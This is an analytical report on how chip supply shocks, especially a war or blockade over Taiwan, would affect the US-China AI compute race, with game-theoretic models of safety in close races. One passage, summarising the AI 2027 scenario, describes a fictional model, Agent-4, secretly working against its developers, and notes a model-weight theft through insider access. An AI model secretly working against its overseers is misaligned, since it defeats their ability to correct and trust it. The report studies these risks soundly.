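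Concentration among laboratories could rise even without another shock. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute keeps growing a third faster than the world's, their share will double in two and a half years. A long setback at one of them would slow this trend only if the spare chips went to smaller laboratories rather than to the other leader.

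Government supervision could also favour large laboratories. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards against hacking. After the suspension, it promised the government early access to important new models, dedicated staff and a significant amount of compute for testing. Small laboratories would find such commitments much harder to afford, just as small satellite suppliers struggled to afford export compliance.

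Customers who fear another suspension may want a second supplier, which could spread business more widely. Allied governments may also pay for models of their own. Either change could help smaller developers, but most would still need to rent chips. For example, a European company that replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 with an open-weight model on Amazon's servers would still depend on Amazon.

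## A war or blockade over Taiwan

Amazon depends in turn on Taiwan, where TSMC makes its AI chips, as do Google, Microsoft, Meta and nearly every American AI laboratory. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. If a war or blockade stopped Taiwan's exports, the United States would lose almost all of its supply of new AI chips. China would lose fewer chips, because American export controls have already cut it off from most of them. The shock could shrink the American lead in compute, or end it if China made enough chips of its own.

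### What each side gets from Taiwan

TSMC makes the big American designers' chips as well as Jalapeño, OpenAI's first AI chip of its own, which it designed with Broadcom. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan. American companies could not easily make up for lost Taiwanese output. According to CNAS (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said that wafer supply is already holding back AI more than electricity is.

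TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but even American-made chips have to go to Taiwan for packaging, according to *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, an April 2026 opinion article in The Straits Times. A blockade would hold up those chips too.

Chinese AI chips come mostly from SMIC's fabs on the mainland, because TSMC can no longer make them without American permission. Beijing may make this separation from TSMC permanent. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign fabs for advanced chips.

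Chinese developers still use many chips from Taiwan, because TSMC made nearly all the Nvidia chips that they import, smuggle or rent abroad. By ChinaTalk's count, those three sources provided about 68% of the compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress has lower figures, attributing nearly a quarter of China's supply to remote access and a fifth to smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* (December 2026).

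### The exposure of an economy and the exposure of its AI

Epoch AI estimated in an October 2026 study that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, the kind USGS used for gallium, and modelled a Taiwan shock and a break in US-China trade.

These tables show hidden dependence. Suppose a carmaker spends 2% of the value of its cars on chips and 20% on electronic parts, and the maker of those parts spends 30% of its own revenue on chips. The carmaker then depends on chips for 2% of the car's value directly and for another 6% through its parts, or 8% in all. Economists repeat the step for the suppliers of the suppliers. If *A* is the table of what each industry needs per dollar of output, the total needs are

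*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The row for chips gives the value of chips, at any number of steps, in a dollar of each industry's output. A country's exposure can then be measured as

exposure = sum over industries of (share of the economy × chips per dollar of output)

Ordinary tables make this hard because they group chips with finished computers. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, uses newer data that separates them.

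China scores high on such a measure because manufacturing, especially of electronics, is a large part of its economy. Two forecasts also show China losing more output than the United States, though by a smaller margin. In a report that Insurance Journal (2026) republished, Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war over Taiwan between the United States and China would cut Chinese GDP by 11% and American GDP by 6.6% in the first year. Those figures also include the effects of lost trade and a fall in financial markets, so they do not measure exposure to chips alone. An industry report from 2022 predicted that a blockade would cut Chinese output by 16% and American output by 11%, according to Finviz.

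None of these figures measures how exposed a country's frontier AI is, because most of the chips in an input-output table go into ordinary products. At one point TSMC made 70% of the world's smartphone chipsets and 35% of the microcontrollers in cars, according to Vision of Humanity. If a Chinese factory cannot get a two-dollar controller, it cannot ship a washing machine, which lowers China's GDP but does not delay AI training.

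Input-output tables can also miss AI chips, because they record only what industries use up in production, and national accounts treat a data centre's servers as an investment, like a building. Unless researchers add investment separately, the result hardly reflects the effect of an American cloud company receiving no new servers for a year. Bloomberg Economics acknowledges a similar gap in its own estimate of the American loss, which could be larger if AI investment slumped.

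In Bloomberg's war scenario, China loses a smaller share of its chip-dependent production than the United States but a larger share of its GDP. The scenario assumes that China, which has 32% of the world's capacity to make older types of chips, stops exporting its chips. Outside China, a shortage of chips then cuts production of advanced electronics by 75% and of other goods that use chips by 65%. Inside China, the cut is only 30%. China's GDP falls further because China relies more on manufacturing and its trade with the United States stops.

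A simple measure of how exposed a country's frontier AI is to a war or blockade is the share of its compute that comes from Taiwan. That share is nearly 100% for the United States. For China it is about 45%, adding up the Institute for Progress's figures for rented and smuggled chips, or 68% by ChinaTalk's count, which includes legal imports. By this measure, American AI is about one and a half to two times as exposed as Chinese AI, although the Chinese economy as a whole is more exposed than the American one.

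### Quarantine, blockade, destruction and capture

A crisis over Taiwan could take several forms, which would affect the supply of chips very differently.

| Event | New AI chips for the United States | New AI chips for China | Foreign tools and service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine: China inspects traffic but lets some through | As many as Beijing allows | Little change | Continue, unless the allies retaliate |
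| Blockade: nothing leaves Taiwan | Almost none until it ends | Mainland output only | China risks losing them |
| War that destroys the fabs | Almost none for years, except from fabs elsewhere | Mainland output, with more breakdowns | China loses most of them |
| Capture of working fabs | As many as Beijing allows | Many more, if the fabs keep running | Decide whether the fabs keep running |

*Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes how China might use a quarantine to take control of TSMC without an invasion. In its scenario, set in 2027, the Chinese military holds live-fire exercises around Taiwan for three months. Beijing demands that ships stop for inspection at a mainland port or off the coast of Fujian, and that aircraft land first on the mainland. President Xi Jinping assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments are safe, but insurers warn other ships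 away, and Taiwan runs low on food and fuel. Chinese state buyers then offer to buy 51% of TSMC, whose market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion, and Beijing promises safe passage if Taiwan accepts.

Collins and Erickson consider a quarantine unlikely but dangerous, because an American president might hesitate to fire first at ships whose crews say they are inspecting cargo. Beijing could adjust the pressure from week to week. In principle, its inspectors could let phone and car chips through and hold back AI chips. A quarantine could therefore be very one-sided while doing relatively little damage to China's own factories. The United States and its allies could respond by refusing to service chipmaking machines in China.

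A full blockade would stop TSMC's exports and soon its production, because its fabs need imported gas and chemicals. It would also stop most other Taiwanese trade. Rhodium Group estimates that $565 billion of trade would be at high risk, not counting electronics. Bloomberg Economics assumes the United States and China would still trade during a blockade, but with tariffs of 50% on each other's goods.

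A short blockade would delay American developers without changing the lead much. By IFP's figures for 2026, three months without deliveries would have left the stock of Nvidia chips about 14% smaller at the end of the year. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that shortfall would set American developers back about 25 days, or less if TSMC kept making chips and shipped its stockpile afterwards. Chinese developers would also lose some smuggled and rented chips.

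**War that destroys the fabs.** Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial sites, so Bloomberg Economics thinks damage to the fabs may be unavoidable even if China aims carefully. Cyberattacks could also cut off the fabs' power, and engineers might refuse to work under fire. Bloomberg Economics estimates that the war would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global GDP, more than the financial crisis of 2007–09 or the Covid pandemic.

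The chip shortage would outlast the fighting. New fabs take years to build, and ASML would have to replace many EUV machines at once. Bloomberg's estimate covers only the first year, so it leaves out most of this delay.

China would lose more than forecasts for its economy suggest. Its companies would almost certainly lose access to the chips they rent in the United States and allied countries. Smuggling would slow because there would be few new chips to smuggle. SMIC's lithography machines come largely from the Netherlands and need spare parts and trained engineers, so its output could fall as machines broke down.

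China could also interrupt American production outside Taiwan. It makes about half of the world's printed circuit boards, which hold the chips in nearly every electronic device. USCC warns that losing them would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy also comes from China. That share is small, but a shortage of a single material can stop a fab.

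**Capture of working fabs.** Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, warned in 2021 that if China absorbed Taiwan, the United States could go from "two generations ahead to maybe two generations behind". In 2022, a Chinese economist said that if China faced sanctions like those on Russia, it must seize TSMC.

Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, calls captured fabs a "hollow prize". TSMC needs EUV machines from the Netherlands, American and British design software, and specialised chemicals mostly from Japan. If those countries stopped supplying TSMC, its fabs could not run for long. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make its fabs inoperable.

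Collins and Erickson are less confident that the allies would cut TSMC off after a takeover without an invasion. Apple, Nvidia and the American economy would then depend on a Chinese-controlled company, and an embargo would immediately cut off their chips. They note that Western governments hesitated to punish Russian oil exports for fear of higher prices at home, and argue that TSMC matters several times more than Russian oil. China could keep selling chips to American companies, which would then lobby against sanctions. It could also build new fabs on the mainland and forbid TSMC to expand in Arizona.

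But they also expect trouble inside the fabs, where staff might refuse to work for a Chinese owner or quietly sabotage the machines. Even slightly careless work could ruin TSMC's output.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how the takeover happens. After an invasion, public anger and wartime sanctions would make an embargo on TSMC likely, and the captured fabs would soon be worth little more than destroyed ones. If the takeover came through a share sale under pressure, the fabs would still make chips for the whole world, and countries would find it much harder to agree on an embargo. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, based on a tabletop exercise, concluded that the United States would generally have no good options after unification, whether peaceful or contested, because it had not built enough fabs elsewhere beforehand.

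### Years to parity

If a war destroyed the fabs, how long would the American lead in compute last? Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%. Suppose the war begins with those shares and the United States gets no new chips, while China adds 3% of the prewar world total in the first year and doubles its output every year after that.

The last column of the table gives the lead in effective compute and assumes that algorithms on both sides double in efficiency each year.

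| Years after the war begins | United States | China | Ratio | American lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 10 | 7.2 | 23 |
| 1 | 72 | 13 | 5.5 | 18 |
| 2 | 72 | 19 | 3.8 | 13 |
| 3 | 72 | 31 | 2.3 | 8 |
| 4 | 72 | 55 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 5 | 72 | 103 | 0.7 | China ahead |

China catches up after about four years and four months, but at first the war lengthens the American lead as measured in months. Having 7.2 times China's effective compute would amount to a lead of about 11 months if China's were growing ninefold a year. Under the war assumptions it amounts to 23 months, because China's compute is also growing much more slowly. The American lead is still longer than 11 months two years into the war.

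The result depends heavily on how fast Chinese production grows.

| Yearly change in Chinese output | Years to parity |
|---|---|
| No growth | 21 |
| Grows by half | 6 |
| Doubles | 4.4 |
| Triples | 3.3 |

It is optimistic to assume that China's output would double every year. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output would barely grow before 2028, and even Epoch AI's optimistic calculation for 2030 implies roughly a doubling each year. Starting China at three points is also slightly generous. The world probably had at least 43 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, so Huawei's output that year was about two points, and other Chinese companies made less. If China started at two points and doubled its output every year, parity would take five years.

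The war would make rapid growth harder, since SMIC would have to expand while losing foreign parts and service. China's best chance of a sudden increase in supply may be to make more of its factories' output usable. Hindustan Times reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT has started to produce HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but that only a fifth of its output is usable. If CXMT raised that to four-fifths, the same factories would supply four times as much memory.

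Other changes to the example matter less. If a tenth of each side's chips failed every year, China would catch up in just under four years. If American developers could also use all 18 points of compute outside both countries, that would delay parity by four or five months. Those 18 points are a lot at the start of the war, but in the fifth year China would produce that much in less than five months.

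China might match American models well before it matched American compute, because in 2026 its models were already closer to American ones than its compute would suggest. Much would depend on whether American laboratories kept publishing or leaking their methods, and on how each government used its country's chips, which either might requisition for the war.

A war would probably make the AI industry more concentrated in both the United States and China. American companies that already own chips could charge more to rent them out, and five companies own most of the world's supply. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to compete for a fixed stock. In China, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and are first in line for the best domestic ones, according to Hindustan Times. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have less to fall back on.

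### Fabs outside Taiwan

The United States would not lose its entire supply of advanced chips, because some fabs outside Taiwan can make them. TSMC, the most important supplier in Arizona, plans six fabs there. One was working early in 2026, reportedly with few defective chips, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* gives a slightly different plan of three plants, with four more by 2028. Samsung is investing about $45 billion in two factories in Taylor, Texas, where Tesla is its first major customer. Intel is expanding in Arizona and may build a $100 billion site in Ohio. Nvidia has agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and work with it on AI chips.

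These projects should raise American chipmaking capacity by about half by 2030. Jacobs reports that the country would still make only about 10% of the world's chips of all kinds. President Trump has said he expects 50% by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the Arizona fabs will make a meaningful difference in time, because AI is developing quickly and the fabs face shortages of workers and water.

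But American AI chips used only about an eighth of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, and companies other than TSMC, mainly Samsung, make about a tenth of all advanced chips, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced capacity at only 62%, probably because it uses a broader definition, and that would leave even more capacity outside Taiwan. If AI companies outbid phone makers for all the capacity outside Taiwan, those fabs might supply enough logic dies to match a large part of what American AI used in 2025.

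They could not do so immediately, because engineers have to redesign a chip before a different company can make it, and Samsung has struggled to make its most advanced chips reliably. Demand for AI chips has also grown since 2025. Packaging may be the harder problem, because American AI chips already use most of the world's advanced packaging capacity, and most of that capacity is in Taiwan. A new packaging plant in Arizona might therefore protect American AI more than another fab would.

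How fast this production grows matters more than its initial size. In IFP's forecast for 2026, the stock of Nvidia chips more than doubles in a year. At that rate, the United States would add about 90 points a year. If fabs outside Taiwan supplied a tenth of that, or nine points a year, and their output didn't grow, China would catch up in about five years and two months, only ten months later than if the United States got no new chips.

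If those fabs supply only three points in the first year but double their output annually, as China does, the gap stays at 62 points and China never catches up. The American advantage would still shrink from 7.2 times to about 2.1 times after four years. American developers would therefore gain more from fabs that could expand during a war than from a large stockpile of chips. Expanding them would require new lithography machines from the Netherlands and memory from South Korea. The memory might not arrive, because Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cut South Korea's GDP by 23%.

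### Do chips protect Taiwan?

Taiwanese leaders have sometimes described their chip industry as a "silicon shield". In this view, China will not attack because it would lose chips that its economy needs, and the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs the chips too.

The economic forecasts support the first part of this argument. A Chinese leader who expects a war to cost 11–16% of GDP has a strong reason not to start one. But Beijing may consider unification worth the loss. Defense Priorities thinks China may accept enormous economic losses if it fears losing Taiwan for good, so the shield is weak when Taiwan needs it most. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that China wanted Taiwan long before AI mattered, and that its plans to stop using Taiwanese fabs would make little sense if the fabs were why it wanted Taiwan.

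Lawfare suggests that American export controls may also have weakened the shield by cutting China off from the island's most advanced chips, since China has less reason to protect factories whose products it cannot buy. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres could add to this effect, because a war would not deprive Chinese companies of chips they can already no longer rent abroad. However, the controls cover mainly AI chips. Chinese companies can still buy many Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and appliances, which account for much of the economic damage in the forecasts.

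China could be tempted to attack Taiwan if the United States depended on the island's chips more than China did. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that the United States would become much more vulnerable if China stopped needing Taiwan's fabs first, because China could then stop the growth of American compute while its own continued. RAND also judged that the world's dependence on Taiwan gives China a potential advantage over the United States. If AI improves military planning, as Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* predicts, the country with more compute might also be better at fighting over Taiwan.

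The parity example makes this temptation look weaker. Even under optimistic assumptions, China would remain behind in compute for more than four years, and the war would have badly damaged its economy and perhaps its chip industry. Such a war would make sense for AI reasons only if Chinese leaders expected American AI to become decisive soon and believed that nothing less drastic could slow it.

New American fabs could both lower and raise the risk of an attack on Taiwan. Once they are running, an attack will do less damage to American AI, so China will have less to gain, but the United States will also have less reason to defend the island. While the fabs are still under construction, China could conclude that it should act before they open. Defense Priorities makes a similar argument about American military preparations, which it thinks might convince Beijing that its chances will only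 get worse. It recommends easing tensions with China while the United States and its allies build more fabs, since a war between the two powers would do far more harm than the loss of Taiwanese chips.

In 2026, American intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed date for unification, according to The Straits Times. Bloomberg Economics also considers war unlikely for now but thinks the risk is growing. The economic damage it estimates gives China a stronger reason to avoid an invasion than a quarantine, because Beijing could stop a quarantine at any time and a quarantine need not close any fabs. The silicon shield also offers the least protection against a quarantine, because China could keep receiving the Taiwanese chips it needs while deciding how many the United States gets.

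## One-sided shocks in takeoff scenarios

Whether a war over Taiwan could make sense as a way to slow American AI depends on how much a lead is worth during takeoff. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so the evidence comes from arithmetic, written scenarios, game theory and one experiment with human volunteers.

### What a lost month costs

Suppose a laboratory's progress is proportional to its compute, and it loses half its chips for six months. It makes only three months of progress in that time and ends up three months behind schedule. If its capability, measured as effective compute, normally grows ninefold a year, the delay leaves it lower than it would have been by a factor of 9^(1/4), or 1.7. With hundredfold growth, the factor is 3.2. OpenAI's 25 days of pauses in 2026 would have lowered its capability by a factor of at most 1.2 with ninefold growth and 1.4 with hundredfold growth.

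Before takeoff, halving a laboratory's chips probably slows it by less than half, because its researchers can still read, plan and write code. Once AI does the research, both the researchers and their experiments run on the laboratory's chips. In the scenario *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of a model work at about 50 times human speed, but algorithmic progress is only about 50 times as fast as it would be with human researchers, because a shortage of compute limits experiments. Assuming that progress is proportional to compute therefore becomes more reasonable as takeoff goes on.

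### When a gap compounds and when it closes

Faster research does not by itself lengthen a lead measured in months. If two laboratories have the same chips and methods but one starts two months late, the late starter does in May what the other did in March, however much AI accelerates their work. The lead stays at two months, but the gap in capability grows as research speeds up.

The lead in months grows if the leader also has more compute. In August 2027 of the scenario, AI systems make algorithmic research 25 times as fast as humans alone would at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and ten times as fast at DeepCent, its Chinese rival. DeepCent is two months behind. If its pace stayed the same, it would be three and a half months behind a month later. Its own AI systems are improving too, so the lag should grow more slowly.

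Money can also compound a lead. Phillips-Robins describes a loop in which more chips mean better products, which bring in revenue to spend on research. This loop is slow because building a new fab with the extra revenue takes years. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on US-China competition, describes a faster loop in which chips let a laboratory run more experiments, the experiments lead to better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors.

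Copying limits the leader's advantage, but it has to be faster during takeoff to keep the gap small. When algorithms double in efficiency every year, a follower who copies with a six-month delay faces a leader whose algorithms are at most 1.4 times as efficient. If algorithms improved 50-fold a year, the same delay would allow a gap of about 7 times, and the follower would have to copy everything within a month to keep the gap at 1.4 times.

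Stealing a model is quicker than learning how to make one. In February 2027 of the scenario, Chinese agents use an insider's access to steal OpenBrain's best model, copying about 4% of it from each of some 25 servers in under two hours. The theft nearly closes the gap between DeepCent's models and OpenBrain's. But six months later DeepCent is doing research at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips, so the gap opens again.

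A gap can also close because the leader runs out of discoveries. In an example from Kokotajlo and his co-writers, AI makes research 100 times as fast, so the cost of training a given model halves every 3.65 days. They suggest this might happen only five to ten times before progress levels off, which would take 18 to 37 days. A follower a few months behind would reach the same plateau soon after. A one-sided loss of chips therefore does lasting damage mainly when the leader guards its models well and research is still far from that plateau.

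### Centralisation and the two-month lead in AI 2027

*AI 2027* was published in April 2025 and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. It gives 2027 as the most likely year for its main events, though its median forecasts were later. It also estimates that progress through that year could be up to five times slower or faster than the scenario describes. The scenario is more useful for following the consequences of a compute gap than for predicting dates.

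In the scenario, American export controls leave China with about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and its best models are six months behind. Both figures are close to the real estimates for that year. China responds by merging its AI companies' research under DeepCent and sending more than 80% of its new chips to a single site beside the Tianwan nuclear power station. By August 2027, China has 10% of the world's compute, and DeepCent uses almost all of it. American companies together have 70%, but OpenBrain has only 20%.

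The table converts these shares into leads, assuming equally good algorithms. The last row shows the leads if the US carried out a contingency plan to take the data centres of OpenBrain's domestic rivals and give them to OpenBrain.

| Comparison | Ratio of compute | Lead with ninefold growth | Lead with hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All American companies and all of China | 7 | 11 months | 5 months |
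| OpenBrain and DeepCent | 2 | 4 months | 2 months |
| OpenBrain with its rivals' data centres, and DeepCent | 5 | 9 months | 4 months |

In the scenario, China reduces a sevenfold disadvantage to a twofold one by dividing its existing chips among far fewer developers. Estimates of national compute cannot show this kind of adaptation. The United States could do the same, but its AI industry would also become far more concentrated. In reality, dozens of Chinese developers still shared the country's chips in 2025.

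The two-month lead becomes important in September 2027, when OpenBrain's researchers find circumstantial evidence that their newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. The safety team wants to stop using the model, but others reply that a pause could give China the lead. The story then splits into two endings, one where OpenBrain keeps racing and one where it slows down.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain loses its lead when it returns to older models and builds a safer but less capable successor. It can hope to regain the lead because the government has given it its American rivals' compute, leaving it with five times as much as DeepCent. This advantage lets OpenBrain be more cautious than its two-month lead in models would have allowed. China also sees the advantage, and considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown.

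The leader's nearest rival may also be in the same country. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a variant of the scenario, has two American companies one month behind OpenBrain. This looks closer to the real industry, where estimates of compute put OpenAI and Google DeepMind about two weeks apart at the end of 2025.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's paper, published on 14 May 2026, sketches two scenarios for 2028. By then, the company expects "transformative" AI, which it describes as a country of geniuses in a data centre.

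In one scenario, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. American models are 12–24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. A capability that American laboratories release in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules. In the other scenario, Washington has done little. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China's army and industry adopt them quickly, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

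Anthropic has a commercial stake in this argument. It asks for tighter chip controls, penalties for distillation and government support for exports of American AI, all of which would weaken its competitors or enlarge its market. In May, Anthropic complained that Chinese companies could train models on American chips in South-East Asia, and the government has since restricted this through the November rule on overseas data centres.

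Anthropic's range of 12–24 months for the US lead over China depends on keeping China out of the takeoff, by stopping it from copying US models as well as from getting chips. Restricting chips also makes copying harder, since distillation takes compute. Anthropic cites a study which found that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China. With equally good algorithms, that amounts to a lead of about 13 months if China's effective compute grows ninefold a year and 21 months if it grows fourfold. If takeoff reaches China as well and its effective compute grows a hundredfold a year, the lead is only about six months.

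Anthropic also argues that a close race would make AI less safe, because companies would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate. It points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they do not show that American laboratories would be more careful if their own lead were longer.

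### Models of safety in a close race

The best-known model of that question is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could develop transformative AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

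Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ, measured in units of safety. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. The follower would then win, and avoid disaster, with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it holds back, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. It holds back as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

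The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ / *e*, or full safety if its lead Δ is at least *e*. With *e* = 0.6 and a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 50%. If a shock sets the follower back by another 0.3, the risk falls to zero. If a shock of that size hits the leader instead, the two teams are level and neither takes any precautions. A shock of 0.6 to the leader puts its rival 0.3 ahead, and the risk is 50% again. In this model, the risk depends on how close the shock leaves the two teams, regardless of which one is ahead.

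What rivals know about each other also matters. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study rivals who are unsure of each other's capabilities. Such rivals have more reason to cut corners if they discover that they are level, and less if they discover that they are far apart. A government that publicises a rival's setback may therefore make its own laboratories less likely to cut corners, while reporting that the rival has caught up may make them more likely to.

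Economists who study contests also expect a wide gap between rivals to reduce effort. In a standard model, two sides spend money to win a prize, and each dollar from the stronger side counts for *a* dollars from the weaker one. Each side spends a share *a* / (1 + *a*)² of the prize's value. This share is 25% when the sides are equal, 16% when *a* is 4 and about 8% when *a* is 10. The weaker side spends less because it will probably lose anyway, which lets the stronger side spend less too.

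Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, add a danger that both sides share. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of their top speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would ruin both becomes possible. Suppose its yearly rate is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, and that profits grow at rate *k* when both firms race. Starting level with safety, both do better by pacing themselves together than by racing together if

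λ ≥ (1 − *g*) × *k*

If racing raises profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half of top speed, the threshold is a disaster rate of 5% a year. But a firm that pauses alone is still exposed to its rival's risks. So at intermediate levels of danger, either mutual racing or mutual restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

In the pacing strategy, the leading firm races to a chosen distance beyond safety, then stops until either safety or its rival catches up. The follower never stops racing. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can gain a larger lead before anyone responds. Monitoring therefore helps sustain restraint, although in the simpler models it can make a close race worse.

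In the one experiment, players who were behind showed little sign of the discouragement that the contest models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers in a repeated game. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback at the end. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead.

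This result is weak because the researchers looked at race position only after their planned tests, and its effect was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. They had planned to test whether higher risk or a cautious temperament reduced unsafe choices, but found support for neither. The opponent's last move predicted behaviour better, as the odds of a player making an unsafe choice almost doubled after the opponent had made one. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

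*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about followers from theory. It models two states that can each pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Near parity, both race unless they think losing control of AI would be terrible enough. When the gap is wide and the feared harm is moderate, the leader pauses and the follower races, because the leader's pause is its only chance to catch up. When the feared harm is great enough, both pause. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, although the finding that sometimes only the follower races does not help that campaign.

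### What a side that is falling behind may do

In all of these models, the follower can only develop AI faster or slower. A government can also steal, sabotage or attack.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain why a declining state might start a war that it expects to be costly. Both sides would be better off with a deal, but the rising state cannot credibly promise to keep it, because nothing would stop it from demanding more once it is strong enough.

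A simplified version has three numbers. By acting now, the weaker side could secure a share *p* of whatever is in dispute, at a cost *c*. If it waits, it will be able to hold only a share *q*. It gains by acting if

*p* − *q* > *c*

Suppose China thinks it could secure 40% of the influence over AI by acting now but only 10% if it waits until after an American takeoff. It would then accept any losses it considered less important than 30 percentage points of influence. If it expected to keep 35% by waiting, that limit would fall to 5 points. A war over Taiwan would exceed 5 points, but a cyberattack on a data centre might not. A chip ban that widens the American lead lowers the share China can expect if it waits, and takeoff lowers it further, because each month of lag then means a larger gap in capability.

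*AI 2027* illustrates how falling behind can make a government keener on both war and negotiation. When China learns that it is two months behind and likely to fall further back, its doves suggest trying again to steal OpenBrain's model and its hawks urge action against Taiwan. China, as the weaker side, also wants an arms control treaty, but the United States shows no interest. The United States, though ahead, also prepares to use force. It responds to the first theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent, and the White House asks the Pentagon for plans to strike Chinese data centres.

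Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. If each country can disable the other's data centres, neither can expect to finish a bid for dominance, so both have a reason to hold back. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Fudenberg and Koh cite it as one way to sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

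The threat works only if each side can see a takeoff coming and stop it in time. In *AI 2027*, the American cyberattacks do little immediate damage because China has moved much of its compute to a site with no outside connections. Centralisation protects that compute from hackers but makes it easier to hit with missiles. If only missiles would work, a government has to threaten something close to war over a research project whose progress it can barely observe. If takeoff lasts months, the government has to decide within weeks.

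### When a lead buys time for safety

The length of a lead is also how long the leader can pause before its rival catches up, and a leader working at half speed has about twice as long. OpenBrain's two-month lead would allow a two-month pause or four months at half speed, whereas the longest lead Anthropic hopes for would allow a two-year pause or four years at half speed.

An American laboratory cannot use a lead over China if another American laboratory is two weeks behind it. A shock that sets China back a year then gives the leader no extra time, unless its domestic rivals slow down when it does. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry's resources among more developers shifts them towards speed. Merging the laboratories would help, but would give a few people control over the most powerful AI.

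Agreement is the other route. In September 2026, four months after the company's paper, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capabilities so that safety work can catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon supported him. With a long lead over China, American companies give up less by making such an agreement, but China becomes more anxious about what those companies will do afterwards.

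Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *e* helps to separate the two effects. If second place is nearly worthless, with *e* at 0.9, the leader needs a lead of 0.9 before it takes full precautions. Even then, the follower's position is worth only 0.1, so it attacks if it thinks an attack is worth 0.2. If *e* is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for full precautions, and the follower keeps 0.5 by staying peaceful. A wide lead is therefore most likely to give the leader more time when it can convince its rival that second place will be tolerable, for example by sharing the economic benefits of AI or accepting inspections.

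The danger is probably greatest while the follower expects the gap to widen but can still do something about it. If a ban takes three years to have an effect, the follower has three years in which acting now looks better than acting later. A sudden shock leaves less time to respond, but a country with nuclear weapons can still retaliate however far behind it falls.

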